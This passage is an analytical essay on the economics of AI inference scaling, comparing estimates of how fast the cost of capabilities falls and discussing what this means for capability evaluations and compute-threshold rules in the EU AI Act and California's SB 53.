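*Agent economics* assumes, more pessimistically, that an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length while the human cost grows linearly. If the chance of success halves with every extra hour, a tenfold price cut extends the longest affordable task by only 3.3 hours. The model was later revised after a comment from Ord. The exponential assumption fits agents that have to start again after an error. An agent that notices its errors early and keeps its correct work might avoid the exponential growth, so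 the dispute about cost is partly about search.

Epoch AI's evidence shows that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is falling. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

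Other estimates vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability fell by a median factor of 73 a year, but a different averaging method gave a factor of 32,000, and leaving out one outlying score level gave 27. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of a fixed score fell rapidly. They add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with costlier models, which supports Ord's half of the argument.

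The two positions are compatible, because Ord's data cover the cost of a new ability when it first appears, and Epoch AI's cover how that cost changes afterwards. Suppose an ability first costs $350 an hour and becomes widely useful at $12, a tenth of the human wage. If costs fall five to ten times a year, the ability becomes widely useful after one and a half to two years. If the initial cost of the best new abilities also triples each year, this delay grows by about six to eight months a year. Affordable abilities would then advance at 60–68% of the speed of the most expensive ones, so a forecast based on METR's trend would increasingly overestimate what people use in practice.

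To settle this, researchers would need to know how fast initial costs rise relative to human wages, and how fast they then fall for long, realistic tasks. Ord wants METR to plot hourly cost against release date for more models. To measure the fall, researchers could rerun the same tasks every few months with the cheapest model that succeeds. The tasks should be private and varied because, according to Epoch AI, small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks.

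Hardware also limits how widely an AI capability can be used. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a compute shortage will raise the price of the best models, but that cheaper models will soon match today's best. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once using leading models. If an important ability needed 100 times as much inference per agent, the same hardware would support only about 330,000 to 1.7 million. Forecasts of AI's economic effects therefore have to include the cost of each task as well as the date when a model first succeeds at it.

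### What this means for evaluations and regulation

An evaluator who tests a model with an ordinary budget may miss what someone with more money could get it to do. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. Someone who could afford 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, provided that failures did no harm and success was easy to recognise.

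Villalobos and Atkinson suggested in 2023 that evaluators could use large inference budgets to anticipate which capabilities would later become available at scale. Evaluators would have to publish the budget, harness and cost with each score. If performance from a single reasoning stream levels off early, they would also need to test several harnesses, because raising the token limit alone wouldn't show what a better harness could do.

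Many laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. Parts of the European Union's AI Act apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and a California law known as SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Ord first set out the problem that inference scaling poses for such rules in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), and his later report for the research organisation GovAI gives an example. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds, might use 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷, which is above both.

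Ruiloba Portilla thinks his data slightly weaken this concern, but his exchange rate doesn't. At that rate, 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference replace one order of magnitude of training, so 10,000 times as much inference replaces about 2.9 orders of training, almost the three that Ord assumed. The disagreement is about whether the exchange continues that far before performance levels off. In *Train once, deploy many*, Epoch AI also expects it to work only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Ord's example is therefore most plausible for tasks whose answers are easy to check, where Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest range.

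Neither Ord nor Ruiloba Portilla recommends abandoning the thresholds, because models with more training compute also benefit from inference and are still likely to be the most capable. Ord discusses adding a lower threshold for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference, though this would complicate the rules. Regulators could also rely more on tests of dangerous abilities that assume a large inference budget. Ord notes that the AI Act would allow this but SB 53 wouldn't, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

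Expensive inference also changes the risk from stolen or openly released models. Ord argues that a thief who wanted to run a stolen model for millions of users would still have to pay for most of the computing. But someone who needed only a few answers, such as help with a biological weapon, could afford to spend a lot on each one, which would make a wider range of models capable enough.

Thresholds can also miss abilities that a company uses only internally. Compute spent on search during training counts towards the AI Act's threshold, but according to Ord, the threshold triggers oversight only when the company puts the model on the EU market. If training on search results worked well, a company could improve its private models through many rounds before outsiders could test any of them. Ord therefore sees great value in requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and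 how they plan to improve them in the near term.
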